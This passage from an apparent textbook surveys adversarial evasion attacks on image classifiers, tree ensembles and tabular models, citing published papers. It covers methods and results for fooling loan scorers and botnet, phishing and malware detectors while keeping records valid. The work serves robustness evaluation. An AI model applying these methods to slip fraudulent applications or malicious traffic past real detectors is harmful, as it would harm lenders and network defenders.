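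Bu and colleagues also built a derivative-free attack (DFA), which uses the model's output probabilities instead of gradients and keeps every colour value a whole number. With a limit of 10 levels, each colour value may change by any whole number from −10 to 10. DFA draws five random sets of changes and queries the model on each. When any wrong label is acceptable, a set's score is one minus the second-highest probability, or zero once the label has changed. DFA classes the two sets with the lowest scores as good and the other three as bad.

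DFA chooses how to change an input by comparing earlier samples, whereas PGD uses the gradient. To build a new candidate, DFA copies a good set and picks about ten positions at random. Suppose that at one position the good set has +3, while the bad sets have +7, +9 and −2. Most of the bad values are above 3, so DFA lowers the upper limit there to a random whole number between 3 and 7, then draws a new value from the remaining range. It builds three candidates, queries the model on them, keeps the best five of the eight sets and starts another round.

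On 100 ImageNet photographs, DFA got the model to assign a wrong label to 99%, using 4,746 queries on average. It produced a specific wrong label for 96%, using 12,740 queries on average. That label was the model's eleventh guess, which is easier to reach than a random one. After rounding, a genetic algorithm, the best of the other attacks without gradient access, succeeded on 93% and 84% in the two tests. ZOO, which estimates the gradient from many queries, succeeded on 5% in both.

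Repeated FGSM, taking whole-level steps with the true gradient, scored 100% and 99%. So rounding alone is a weak reason to give up gradients on an ordinary network, because a sensible step size avoids the problem. DFA's thousands of queries are worthwhile only where the attacker can't compute a gradient.

### Gradients for a model that rounds

Rounding can also be part of the model, as a defence. The defender rounds each pixel to one of a few levels before the network receives it, hoping to remove small adversarial changes. With two levels, every value below 0.5 becomes 0 and every other value becomes 1. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.45 and the attacker may raise it by up to 0.1. Raising it to 0.5 would change the network's input from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 0.45 is zero, so the attacker can't learn this from the gradient.

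Athalye and colleagues get around such steps with backward pass differentiable approximation. Their attack keeps the rounding on the forward pass, which computes the loss. On the backward pass, which computes the gradient, it treats rounding as if it returned its input unchanged, with a slope of 1. If the network's loss rises with that pixel, the attack now adds 0.01 at each iteration, and after five iterations the pixel reaches 0.50 and its rounded value flips.

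The approximation works because a rounded value is close to the original. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the smooth function on both the forward and backward passes made the attack much weaker or useless in tests, because the search then optimises against a different model from the one being attacked.

Athalye and colleagues used this method to break thermometer encoding, which writes a pixel as a row of ones followed by zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The designers' own attack on these discrete codes left the model with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031. By replacing each jump with a ramp on the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy to 0% at the same limit, and to 1% at about half of it. The discrete code had blocked the designers' search, but each code was still computed from a pixel value that could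 vary smoothly. A one-hot encoding of a road user's type has no such value behind it.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, used a closer stand-in for rounding. If the permitted levels are c₁ to cₖ, they replace the rounded value of x on the backward pass with

g(x) = Σ cₜ·e^(−α|x − cₜ|) / Σ e^(−α|x − cₜ|).

This is an average of the levels in which nearer levels count for more. As α grows, g(x) approaches true rounding. With levels 0 and 1 and α = 10, a pixel at 0.3 gives about 0.02, one at 0.45 gives 0.27, and one at 0.5 gives 0.5, so the attack has a slope to climb. Chen and colleagues then measured how much protection rounding really gives to models with ordinary training:

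| Images | Levels | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 256 | 99.17% | 0.00% |
| MNIST | 2 | 98.76% | 75.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 95.01% | 4.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 83.66% | 9.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 38.30% | 18.05% |
| ImageNet | 256 | 94.50% | 27.50% |
| ImageNet | 8 | 88.10% | 30.80% |

Most of the MNIST result is genuine robustness rather than another hidden gradient. Nearly every MNIST pixel is close to 0 or 1, and the attack could move each by at most 0.3. An ink pixel at 1 that falls to 0.7 still rounds to 1, so the change never reaches the network. Chen and colleagues also show how to prove robustness for particular images by listing every level each pixel could round to within the attack's limit and checking that the model classifies all the resulting images correctly. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 photographs don't form separate clusters. Rounding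 them to two levels ruins the picture, while using more levels leaves many pixels close to a threshold between levels.

The gradient can therefore be zero whether the model is safe at that point or about to fail. To tell which, a tester has to find how far away the next jump is.

### A loan model made of steps

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and ends at a leaf that holds a number. A tree ensemble adds or averages the numbers from many trees. Random forests and boosted trees, including those built with the XGBoost software, are tree ensembles that lenders and security teams widely use on records.

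For example, an ensemble might score applicants by adding the outputs of two decision trees, each with one split. The first tree gives +0.6 if income is below 30,000 and −0.4 otherwise. The second gives +0.3 if age is below 25 and −0.2 otherwise. The model rejects an applicant whose total is above zero.

| | Age 25 or over | Age under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Income 30,000 or more | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Income under 30,000 | +0.4 | +0.9 |

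An applicant aged 26 who earns 31,000 scores −0.6, and the model accepts. Changing the income by a pound or the age by a day doesn't change the score, so both entries of the gradient are zero and FGSM returns the record unchanged. But if the income is 29,999, only 1,001 lower, the score is +0.4 and the model rejects the applicant. A drop of about 3% in income should hardly change a careful lender's decision. The backward-pass trick of substituting the identity function doesn't carry over directly, because a tree's score doesn't resemble the income it was computed from.

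Estimating the gradient from queries doesn't help either. An attacker can compare the score at 31,000 with the score at 30,900, but both are −0.6, and so is every other score down to 30,000. ZOO relies on comparisons like this. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) ran ZOO against an XGBoost model that detects phishing links. Averaged over attack budgets from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature, the model's accuracy was 0.980 under ZOO, compared with 0.981 with no attack. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradient, the average was 0.362.

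In a separate test, Rajhans and Khawarev raised ZOO's number of gradient estimates from 20 to 200, but the XGBoost model's robustness figure stayed at 0.920. ZOO did slightly better against a random forest on the same data, where the figure was 0.915 in the main test. They attribute the difference to the forest's averaging over many trees, which makes the steps smoother. An evaluator who had run only ZOO would have concluded that the XGBoost model was almost perfectly robust.

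The 0.362 also needs some caution because it comes from a single run on 300 records. In addition, the paper describes the phishing features as taking two or three values. A yes-or-no feature has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a shift of 0.3 standard deviations moves it by at most 0.15, to a value that is neither yes nor no. Square Attack showed that the model's output jumps at points close to real records, but not that a phisher could build a link with those features.

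### Measuring the distance to the boundary

The score in the loan example is flat, but the distance to the nearest rejection changes smoothly with the direction in which the attacker moves. With income measured in thousands and age in years, lowering income alone flips the decision after a distance of just over 1. If the attacker also lowers age by t years for every thousand of income, the distance becomes √(1 + t²), which is 1.41 for t = 1 and 1.12 for t = 0.5. The distance falls towards the best direction, t = 0, so an attacker who can measure it can follow its slope even though the score has none.

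An attacker can locate the decision boundary using only the model's final decisions. If the model rejects an applicant with an income of 20,000 and accepts the same applicant at 31,000, the attacker can repeatedly halve the interval between them, keeping the half that contains the boundary. The model rejects at 25,500, 28,250 and 29,625, accepts at 30,312.50 and rejects at 29,968.75. These five queries narrow the boundary to a range of about 344.

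Two well-known attacks use the boundary in a similar way, and both were built for models that return only a label. The Boundary Attack, by Wieland Brendel and colleagues, starts from an input that the model already gets wrong. It takes small steps towards the original, checking each time that the answer is still wrong. HopSkipJump, as Rajhans and Khawarev describe it, first uses a binary search to find a point on the boundary. It then makes small random changes around that point, notes which ones keep the answer wrong, and averages them to estimate the direction that leads most directly into the region of errors. The attack steps in that direction, searches back towards the original, and repeats. Rajhans and Khawarev ran it for eight rounds with 20 random changes in each.

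Both attacks finish close to the boundary, which explains why the Boundary Attack fell from 100% to 28% when Bu and colleagues rounded its images. Rounding can also undo an attack on the loan model. If the search stops at an income of 29,999.70 and the form accepts only whole pounds, the income rounds to 30,000 and the model accepts the applicant.

### Exact attacks by integer programming

With full access to the trees, an attacker can do without both gradients and repeated queries. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, start from the fact that two inputs with the same answers to every question get the same score. The search can therefore run over answers instead of incomes and ages. In the loan model, let p be 1 if income is below 30,000 and 0 otherwise, and let q be 1 if age is below 25 and 0 otherwise. The total score is then p +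 0.5q − 0.6. To reject the applicant while changing as few fields as possible, solve:

minimise p + q, subject to: p + 0.5q ≥ 0.6, and p and q are each 0 or 1.

This is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and the rules are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers first drop the whole-number rule. The best answer is then p = 0.6 and q = 0, with an objective value of 0.6. An income is either below 30,000 or not, so p cannot really be 0.6, but the result proves that no valid answer can have an objective value below 0.6. The solver then considers p = 0 and p = 1 separately. With p = 0, even q = 1 gives only 0.5, which is too little. With p = 1, the rule holds and the objective value is 1. This proves that the optimal attack changes only one field, income.

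A real ensemble needs more variables and constraints. Each tree gets one variable per leaf, and a tree's leaf variables must add up to 1, so that exactly one leaf is active. Other constraints link each leaf to the answers that lead to it. If two questions concern the same feature, their answers must be consistent, since an income below 20,000 is also below 30,000. To measure the size of a change and not just the number of fields changed, the program weights each answer by how far the feature has to move to reach the nearest threshold.

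A solver that runs to completion gives stronger evidence than any attack described so far, because it finds the exact size of the smallest harmful change instead of an upper bound. If it finds that no input satisfies the rules, no adversarial example exists.

Exact analysis of tree ensembles can take a lot of computing time. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even deciding whether an ensemble ever gives a positive score is NP-complete. They turn any logic puzzle of a standard type into an ensemble with one tree per clause, whose total is positive only if an input satisfies every clause. A method that was fast on all ensembles would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Particular ensembles may still be easy to analyze. Researchers continue to work on exact analysis, and *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025) and *Quantifying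 Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) both draw on a 2025 method for verifying how sensitive an ensemble is to its inputs.

Kantchelian and colleagues tested their program on 100 images, using models that tell a handwritten 2 from a 6. One model was a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees, each up to four questions deep, with as many as 15,000 questions in total. The solver found the smallest change that would fool the model for every image. The boosted trees and the random forest, which have no gradient, misclassified at most 0.25% of ordinary test images. But by every distance measure they were easier to fool than the other models, including a neural network with a usable gradient.

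That comparison may overstate how much easier the trees are to fool. The researchers had no exact method for the neural network, so they used gradient descent, which may have missed smaller changes that would have fooled it. But they did have an exact method for another model, an ensemble of linear classifiers, which was about as hard to fool as the neural network and harder than the trees.

For large models, there is also a faster, approximate attack. It changes one feature at a time, always choosing the change that raises the score most, until the model's decision flips. It finds each change by passing through every tree once and recording which leaves a single change could reach. This makes the attack fast enough to use during training. Training with it added more than 11 million adversarial images over 1,000 rounds of boosting, each with up to 28 altered pixels, and the final model's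 error on ordinary images was 0.20%.

The exact solver had not finished with this hardened model after a day on a six-core machine. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore report the best attack found within an hour, which again gives only an upper bound on the smallest change needed. By that measure, an attacker had to alter more pixels than for any other model they tested. But fooling the hardened model took smaller changes than fooling the original ensemble when measured by L1 (the sum of all the changes), L2 or L-infinity. Training against attacks that make large changes to a few pixels had made it more sensitive to small changes spread across many pixels.

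An integer program can also enforce linear rules about the input. For a one-hot category with K options, a single equation can require exactly K − 1 of the values to be below 0.5. In the driving scenario, where the options are car, cyclist and pedestrian, this would prevent the solver from returning a mixture of two road users. Kantchelian and colleagues describe this rule but did not need it in their experiments, because the pixels of a handwritten digit can vary independently.

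## Loan and network records with rules between fields

A neural network that scores loans has the usable gradient that a decision tree lacks. Attacks on it run into a different obstacle, the rules that tie one field of a record to another. Suppose a customer asks to borrow 12,000 pounds at 10% a year over 36 months. The lender calculates the monthly instalment as

I = L × R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1),

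where L is the loan amount, R is the monthly interest rate (here 0.833%) and T is the number of months. The instalment is 387.21. If the lender offers only 36 and 60 months, a term of 37 months is invalid, and moving to 60 months forces the instalment down to 254.96. The term has no small valid change, and its one large change drags another field with it.

### What FGSM does to a loan record

Suppose a model rejects this application and an attacker wants it approved. Attacks on records usually rescale each field to run from 0 to 1, so FGSM with ε = 0.05 moves every number by 5% of its range. The lender sets the interest rate, so the attack leaves it alone. With made-up ranges and gradient signs, the result might be:

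| Field | Range | Original | After FGSM | After fixing each field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | 0 to 40,000 | 12,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Term in months | 36 or 60 | 36 | 37.2 | 36 |
| Monthly instalment | 0 to 1,000 | 387.21 | 337.21 | 337.21 |
| Open credit accounts | 0 to 25 | 8 | 6.75 | 7 |
| Home (rent, mortgage, own) | one-hot | (1, 0, 0) | (0.95, 0.05, 0.05) | (1, 0, 0) |

A single step has produced a fractional number of accounts, a loan term that no lender offers and a home recorded as 95% rented. Rounding the numbers and keeping the largest one-hot entry fixes all three. The instalment is still wrong, because borrowing 10,000 over 36 months costs 322.67 a month, not 337.21. Clipping doesn't correct it, since 337.21 is well within the permitted range. Finding the error requires checking the instalment against the amount, the rate and the term.

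Overwriting the instalment with 322.67 would suit this attacker, who wanted a lower instalment anyway. But if the gradient points towards a larger loan and a smaller instalment, recalculating the instalment reverses part of the attack, because no valid record with the same rate and term has both.

### Turning rules into penalties

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) builds the rules into the search. A user writes each rule in a small formal language, and the software turns it into a penalty that is zero when a record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation.

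| Rule | Penalty | Example from the loan |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) | An amount of 10,000 with a limit of 40,000 gives 0 |
| a = b | the difference between a and b | An instalment of 337.21 instead of 322.67 gives 14.54 |
| a is on a list | distance to the nearest listed value | A term of 37.2 months gives 1.2 |
| Both of two rules | the sum of their penalties | |
| Either of two rules | the smaller penalty | |

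Their gradient attack, C-PGD, subtracts the penalties from the loss that PGD maximises:

maximise loss(x + δ) − Σ penaltyᵢ(x + δ), with δ within the budget.

The gradient of this combined objective favours changes that both fool the model and respect the rules. However, some penalties can stop the attack from moving between two valid values. The penalty on the loan term is zero at 36 and 60 months but rises to 12 at 48, so after a small step away from 36, its gradient pushes the term back. C-PGD leaves these non-convex penalties out of the gradient and uses a repair function after each step to correct the fields they concern.

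Simonetto and colleagues tested the attack on two neural networks. One scored credit requests from LCLD, a dataset based on loans from the American company Lending Club. LCLD has 19 fields that an attacker can't change and 10 rules between fields, including the instalment formula. The other neural network detected botnet traffic in CTU-13, a set of network records with 324 unchangeable fields and 360 rules between fields. The attacks started from 4,000 rejected loans and 389 botnet records.

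For comparison, the team also ran ordinary PGD, both alone and followed by Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program that looked for a valid record near PGD's result and within the same budget. In the table, "valid" means that the attack found a record that obeys the rules and stays within the budget. MoEvA2 is the team's gradient-free search.

| Data | Attack | Valid | Fools the model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
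| Loans | PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% |
| Loans | PGD, then solver | 2.43% | 0% | 0% |
| Loans | C-PGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| Loans | MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% |
| Botnet | PGD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Botnet | PGD, then solver | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Botnet | C-PGD | 0% | 17.57% | 0% |
| Botnet | MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every record PGD produced fooled the botnet detector, but none were valid. After the solver made them all valid, the detector caught every one. Repairing a finished attack can fail completely because the solver searches for the nearest valid record without checking whether it still fools the model.

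C-PGD did a little better on loans but found no adversarial records in the botnet data. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this failure to the number of rules. Each of the 360 rules adds a term to the objective, and the gradients of these terms point in different and sometimes opposite directions. MoEvA2's results show that valid adversarial records existed for every botnet example, so C-PGD's failure doesn't measure the detector's robustness.

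### Genetic search

MoEvA2, which later papers call MOEVA, is a genetic algorithm. It improves a population of candidate records by combining, altering and selecting them. It needs the model's output probability but no gradient.

1. Fill the population with copies of the original record.
2. Pick pairs of parents and build new records by taking some field values from one parent and some from the other.
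3. Randomly alter the fields that an attacker may change, keeping each within its own limits.
4. Score every candidate on three quantities: the model's probability for the correct class, the distance from the original, and the total penalty for broken rules.
5. Keep the best candidates and repeat.

Each candidate has three scores, so the algorithm compares candidates by dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. A loan with a rejection probability of 0.4, a distance of 0.2 and a penalty of 0 dominates one that scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0. It doesn't dominate one that scores 0.3, 0.3 and 0, which fools the model better but is further from the original loan. The algorithm keeps the undominated candidates first, then fills any remaining places to preserve variety.

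This lets the search move between terms of 36 and 60 months. One mutation can change the term in a single step and a later one can correct the instalment, provided the candidate survives while the two fields are inconsistent. Starting from copies of the original record also helps, because the original already obeys every rule and its descendants inherit most of its values. Simonetto and colleagues found that random starting records worked less well.

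The same search works on random forests, where the gradient is zero. It found valid adversarial records for 41.51% of loans, 5.41% of botnet records and 31.89% of phishing links. Against a malware detector, it found records that were both valid and misclassified for only 39.30% of examples, although it scored 100% on each criterion when they were measured separately.

The team also tried using rules between fields as a defence. They added yes-or-no fields to the data, each recording whether exactly one of two existing fields was above its average, and required every attack to keep them consistent with the existing fields. C-PGD's success rate on the loan data fell from 9.85% to zero. MoEvA2's fell from 97.48% to 80.43% on the loan data and from 100% to zero on the botnet data.

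The last of these figures is open to doubt, because a lender or network monitor would calculate such a field automatically from the other two, and a real attacker would never have to set it correctly. An attack that also recalculated the extra fields after each change might recover much of its success. After a more conventional defence, retraining the models on MoEvA2's own adversarial records, the attack still succeeded on 85.20% of loans but on only 0.8% of botnet records.

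### Adaptive steps and repaired fields

C-PGD's poor results could mean that gradients don't suit tabular data or that C-PGD uses them badly. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested the second explanation in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. C-PGD shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule whether or not it is making progress. It also always starts from the original record and can get stuck in a region of invalid records. Their new version, CAPGD, changes the search in four ways.

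The step size now depends on progress. It starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, the attack halves it if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the objective or if the best value hasn't improved since the last checkpoint. Each move also blends in a quarter of the previous one, which dampens reversals in direction. The attack runs from two starting points, the original record and a random one within the budget.

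The fourth change is a repair for linked fields. When a rule defines one field by a formula, CAPGD recalculates that field from the others at every iteration. In the loan example, if a step lowers the amount to 10,000, CAPGD immediately changes the instalment to 322.67 and computes the next gradient at that valid combination. The solver in the earlier experiment tried to fix the record only once, after the attack had ended, whereas CAPGD can adjust its later steps whenever a repair undoes some of its progress.

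Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy measured robust accuracy, which is accuracy under attack, and counted invalid records as correctly classified. On rejected loans, a network called RLN had an accuracy of 68.3% both with no attack and under C-PGD, but 0.2% under CAPGD. Across four datasets and five network designs, CAPGD succeeded on 6,597 records that no other gradient attack could turn into valid adversarial examples. C-PGD succeeded on 132 records, and CAPGD also succeeded on all of them.

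Most of C-PGD's failure on loans therefore came from how it searched. An attack that used the same gradient, but took better steps and repaired the records along the way, defeated several networks almost completely.

### Gradient and search on the same records

CAPGD and MOEVA faced the same models and the same records, with an L2 budget of 0.5, which gives an unusually direct comparison between gradients and search. Besides loans and botnet traffic, the data included phishing links with 14 rules between fields and intensive-care patients with 30. These are 8 of the 20 combinations:

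| Data and network | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | Seconds (CAPGD, MOEVA, CAA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% | 1, 75, 17 |
| Phishing, STG | 93.3% | 72.6% | 58.2% | 58.0% | 2, 90, 73 |
| Loans, VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% | 1, 49, 13 |
| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 5, 124, 83 |
| Patients, TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 5, 77, 25 |
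| Botnet, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 4, 107, 116 |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7, 157, 182 |
| Botnet, STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 5, 105, 119 |

Across all 20 combinations, CAPGD, the gradient attack, lowered accuracy more in 10, MOEVA, the search attack, did so in 8, and they tied in 2. Without the botnet data, CAPGD leads 10 to 5 and runs in seconds, while MOEVA takes a minute or more. The two also succeed on different records: CAPGD found 477 adversarial examples that every other attack in the comparison missed, and MOEVA found 953 that the others missed.

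CAA, the combined attack in the table, exploits this difference. It runs CAPGD first, then runs MOEVA only on the inputs where CAPGD failed. CAA gave the lowest accuracy, or tied for it, in 19 of the 20 combinations, and ran up to five times faster than MOEVA alone. On the botnet data, running CAPGD first doesn't help, so CAA takes slightly longer than MOEVA.

On three of these four datasets, an image attack needs little more than small adaptations to work on tables. CAPGD is still recognisably PGD with simple additions, although somebody first had to write down the rules for each dataset. On the botnet data, the adaptations achieved nothing; more gradient steps made no difference, and a larger budget made little. Doubling the search to 200 generations cut the accuracy of two networks to below 40%, and 1,000 generations cut it to zero. Two other networks remained robust throughout, though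 a longer or different search might still break them.

The budget also limits what we can conclude from these figures. If a one-hot category uses plain zeros and ones, switching it moves the input an L2 distance of 1.41, nearly three times the budget. Changing the loan term from 36 to 60 months, on the scale of the earlier loan example, moves it a distance of 1, which is also over the budget. With that encoding, neither attack could make such a switch, so every success would have to come from the numeric fields and would not be evidence that the attack can change a category.

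Changing a record can change the correct answer even when the new record obeys the rules. For example, a customer who asks for 10,000 instead of 12,000 may deserve the loan. Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish valid records from plausible ones. An income can satisfy every written rule and still look odd to a loan officer who compares it with the applicant's job and expenses.

CAA has since become a standard test. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) used it to compare more than 200 models in finance, healthcare and security, with seven defences adapted from image classifiers. Adversarial training can make tabular models much more robust, but it can also severely reduce their accuracy on unattacked inputs. In the 2024 experiments, it raised RLN's accuracy on attacked loans from 0% to 63% but lowered TabNet's accuracy on rejected loans to 0% even without an attack.

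### Rules learned from the data

Experts wrote the rules in all of these experiments, and if they forget one, invalid records can count as successes. *CaFA* (2025), by Ben-Tov and colleagues, takes its rules from the data, using methods that database researchers developed to find errors. These rules are denial constraints, which specify combinations of values that must never occur. For example, no two loans may have the same amount, rate and term but different instalments. Such a rule can be found without knowing the formula for the instalment.

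The attack first uses TabPGD, a version of PGD for mixed types of fields, to make an adversarial record, and CaFA then projects the record onto the mined rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets and two network designs. They report that it produced valid adversarial records more often than earlier attacks did, while changing few fields by small amounts. In the 2021 experiments, PGD followed by a solver had scored zero. The two studies used different data and rules, but the results may also differ because changing only a few fields leaves less for the projection to undo.

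Mining may pick up a pattern that holds only by coincidence in the sample, so that the attack avoids records that are possible, or it may miss a real rule. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured both kinds of error and found their rules better than those in earlier work. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, excluded CaFA from their tests because the tool that mines the rules couldn't handle the number of rules in their datasets. CaFA is currently used on smaller tables. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, chose it to compare neural networks with kernel machines, an older family of models, on census, banking and phishing records.

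Nishad and colleagues learn linear rules differently. If total debt always equals mortgage debt plus card debt, then multiplying the three fields by 1, −1 and −1 and adding the results gives zero for every record. Linear algebra can find such multipliers even if no one knows what the fields mean. The attack then requires each changed record to give a sum no higher than normal records typically do.

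The method misses any rule that isn't linear, including the instalment formula. As written, the limit also applies in only one direction, so a record could break the relation by any amount in the other. The researchers suggest adding several relations into one, but this lets an error of +5 in the first cancel an error of −5 in the second. In data from a water-distribution plant, recorded anomalies broke the learned relation, with an average total of 0.23 compared with 0.01 for normal readings. Those anomalies did happen, so the relation describes how the plant normally runs, not what is physically possible.

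### Penalties that rise until the attack obeys

Nishad and colleagues also change how the search treats a broken rule. With a fixed penalty, an attack gladly breaks a rule whenever doing so raises the model's loss by more than the penalty costs. Their attack, CAPx, uses an augmented Lagrangian, a standard method in constrained optimisation that gives every rule its own adjustable price. If a record breaks rule j by an amount v, the price λ rises:

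λⱼ ← λⱼ + ρⱼ × v.

The factor ρ also grows at intervals while the violation continues, up to a ceiling. The penalty stays small for rules that are easy to satisfy. For a rule the attack keeps breaking, it rises until further violations no longer improve the objective. A separate penalty enforces misclassification, so the attack can't stop at a valid record that the model classifies correctly.

On loan records, whether CAPx outperforms MoEvA2 depends on how much computation the search gets. With 300 rounds each and a population of 64, CAPx produced valid adversarial records for 45.2% of cases and MoEvA2 for 19.4%. With 625 rounds and a population of 640, MoEvA2 did better, at 69.4% compared with 56.6%, though each of its rounds took about six times as long. On intrusion records, CAPx led by 83.8% to 63.4% in the smaller search, and MoEvA2 led by about one percentage point in the larger one.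 All of these runs used CPUs. CAPx can also run on GPUs, which would increase its speed advantage.

A second version, CAPX, looks for one change that works when added to any record. It reached 75.4% on traffic from medical devices but only 2.9% on loans, where the two competing methods reached 0%. The instalment formula is one likely reason for the low result on loans, because adding the same amounts to the loan and the instalment can't satisfy the formula for customers who pay different interest rates.

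### Repair with a diffusion model

Penalties and recalculated fields both need explicit rules. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues, 2025) also uses patterns learned from real records. Its method, CARDIFF, trains a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. The denoising steps tend to move an unusual record towards the training records. CARDIFF alternates between a few PGD steps, which push the record towards an error, and a few denoising steps. After each denoising step, it also moves the record in the direction that most reduces rule violations.

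The team tested it on the loan data and measured the average squared violation of six rules:

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Average squared violation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| C-PGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CARDIFF fooled the model more often than PGD did and broke the rules far less. But its figure for rule violations was still 1.8, and a lender's software either accepts an instalment or rejects it. PGD's accuracy figure suggests that these accuracies count invalid records as successful attacks, since PGD had produced no valid loans in the 2021 tests.

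CAPGD recalculates defined fields at every step, and the 2024 results counted only valid records, so its violation here is hard to explain. The violation is an average of squares, which may hide the explanation. A figure of 157.8 could mean that every record misses a rule by about 12.6, or that one record in a hundred misses it by about 126 and the rest break no rules. The share of records that pass every rule would distinguish these cases, and it is also the figure an attacker would care about.

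CARDIFF needs rules with a usable gradient. Dogoulis and colleagues say it can't enforce discontinuous or combinatorial rules without smoothing or a separate projection, so a loan term that must be either 36 or 60 months is still as hard to handle as before.

### Foundation models for tables

The newest target is the tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on many artificial tables. A lender gives the model a new application and a set of past loans with their outcomes, called the context, and the model predicts the new outcome without further training. Djilani and colleagues attacked two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with full access to the weights and the context. Under CAA, accuracy on rejected loans fell to 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL, while STG, the most robust of the specialised networks, still had an accuracy of 52.6%.

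These models also offer a new way to attack decision trees. A foundation model has a gradient and needs only a sample of labelled records to imitate a lender's system, so it makes a convenient surrogate. Djilani and colleagues found that adversarial records made on foundation models transferred to random forests and XGBoost, and to a lesser extent to other neural networks. These records sometimes worked better than those made on a conventional surrogate.

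As a defence, the researchers gradually replaced records in the context with adversarial versions, leaving the weights unchanged. This raised one model's accuracy on attacked loans from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. An adversarially trained STG reached 81.5%. (The same design with the same kind of defence had collapsed in the 2024 study, where its accuracy on rejected loans was 15.6% before any attack. Djilani and colleagues used carefully tuned models from TabularBench, and the gap shows how much a robustness figure can owe to the training run.)

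### When only single fields are repaired

Many evaluators still run attacks designed for images on tables without adding any rules. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*. Their tool, AURORA, runs each attack in its original form and in a version that rounds integer fields to whole numbers and keeps only the largest entry of each one-hot category. They tested it on 1,000 network records and a detector built from decision trees, which used four fields: bytes sent, longest gap between packets, protocol and connection state.

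HopSkipJump, which follows the decision boundary using only the model's labels, changed the detector's answer on 81.8% of records in its original form. But its output was invalid. The connection state should contain a single one and otherwise zeros, and the attack produced entries as high as 247,739. With the simple repairs, the success rate fell to 42.9% and every category was valid again.

AURORA discounts results that are invalid or too far from the original, which lowers 81.8% to 0.12% and leaves 42.9% unchanged. The formula keeps every discounted score above zero, however bad the records are, so the 0.12% isn't a count of valid successes.

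Invalid attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. AURORA scores each model's robustness out of 100, based on the most effective attacks. When Silva and colleagues used the original attacks, the detector scored 73 because the discount removed nearly all of their successes. With attacks suited to tabular data, it scored 13. Most of that drop came from A2PM, which bases its changes on patterns in real records. A2PM changed the detector's answer on 89.2% of records in 0.17 seconds, while the repaired HopSkipJump took over three minutes.

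For this detector, two small repairs made a useless attack work nearly half the time, though a method designed for tables still did twice as well. But AURORA checks each field separately, and Silva and colleagues leave dependencies between fields to future work. AURORA adds 2 to a record's distance for each category that changes. The typical record from the repaired HopSkipJump had a distance of 4.0, which suggests that both the protocol and the connection state had changed. AURORA's limit for a plausible change was about 4.05, so it allows every combination of the two. An attack could pair UDP with a state that records a connection reset, although UDP has no connections to reset.

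## Program features that cannot be changed independently

A loan record is already a list of numbers, so an attack that ends with a valid list has produced a valid application. A classifier for programs reads numbers that other software has extracted from the program's file, and changing those numbers doesn't change the program. Someone still has to write a program that produces the new numbers, and there may be no such program. The fourth of the five conditions therefore requires a real input that produces the numbers.

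### From a program to its numbers

Take a harmless program that reads a list of temperatures from a file and prints the average. An app store sorts new programs into office tools and games using three counts: how often the program reads a file, how often it calls a drawing function, and how many libraries (packages of ready-made code) it imports. This program's counts are (1, 0, 1). With invented weights, the store's score is

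s = reads − 2 × drawing calls + 0.75 × libraries,

and a positive score means an office tool. The program scores 1.75.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the classifier can mistake this program for a game. The gradient is (1, −2, 0.75), so adding a drawing call looks most promising. If only that count changed, the counts would be (1, 1, 1) and the score would be −0.25, so the classifier would label the program a game. But drawing requires a graphics library, and the program still needs its first library to read the file. The actual counts are therefore (1, 1, 2), which give a score of 0.5, and the classifier still labels the program correctly.

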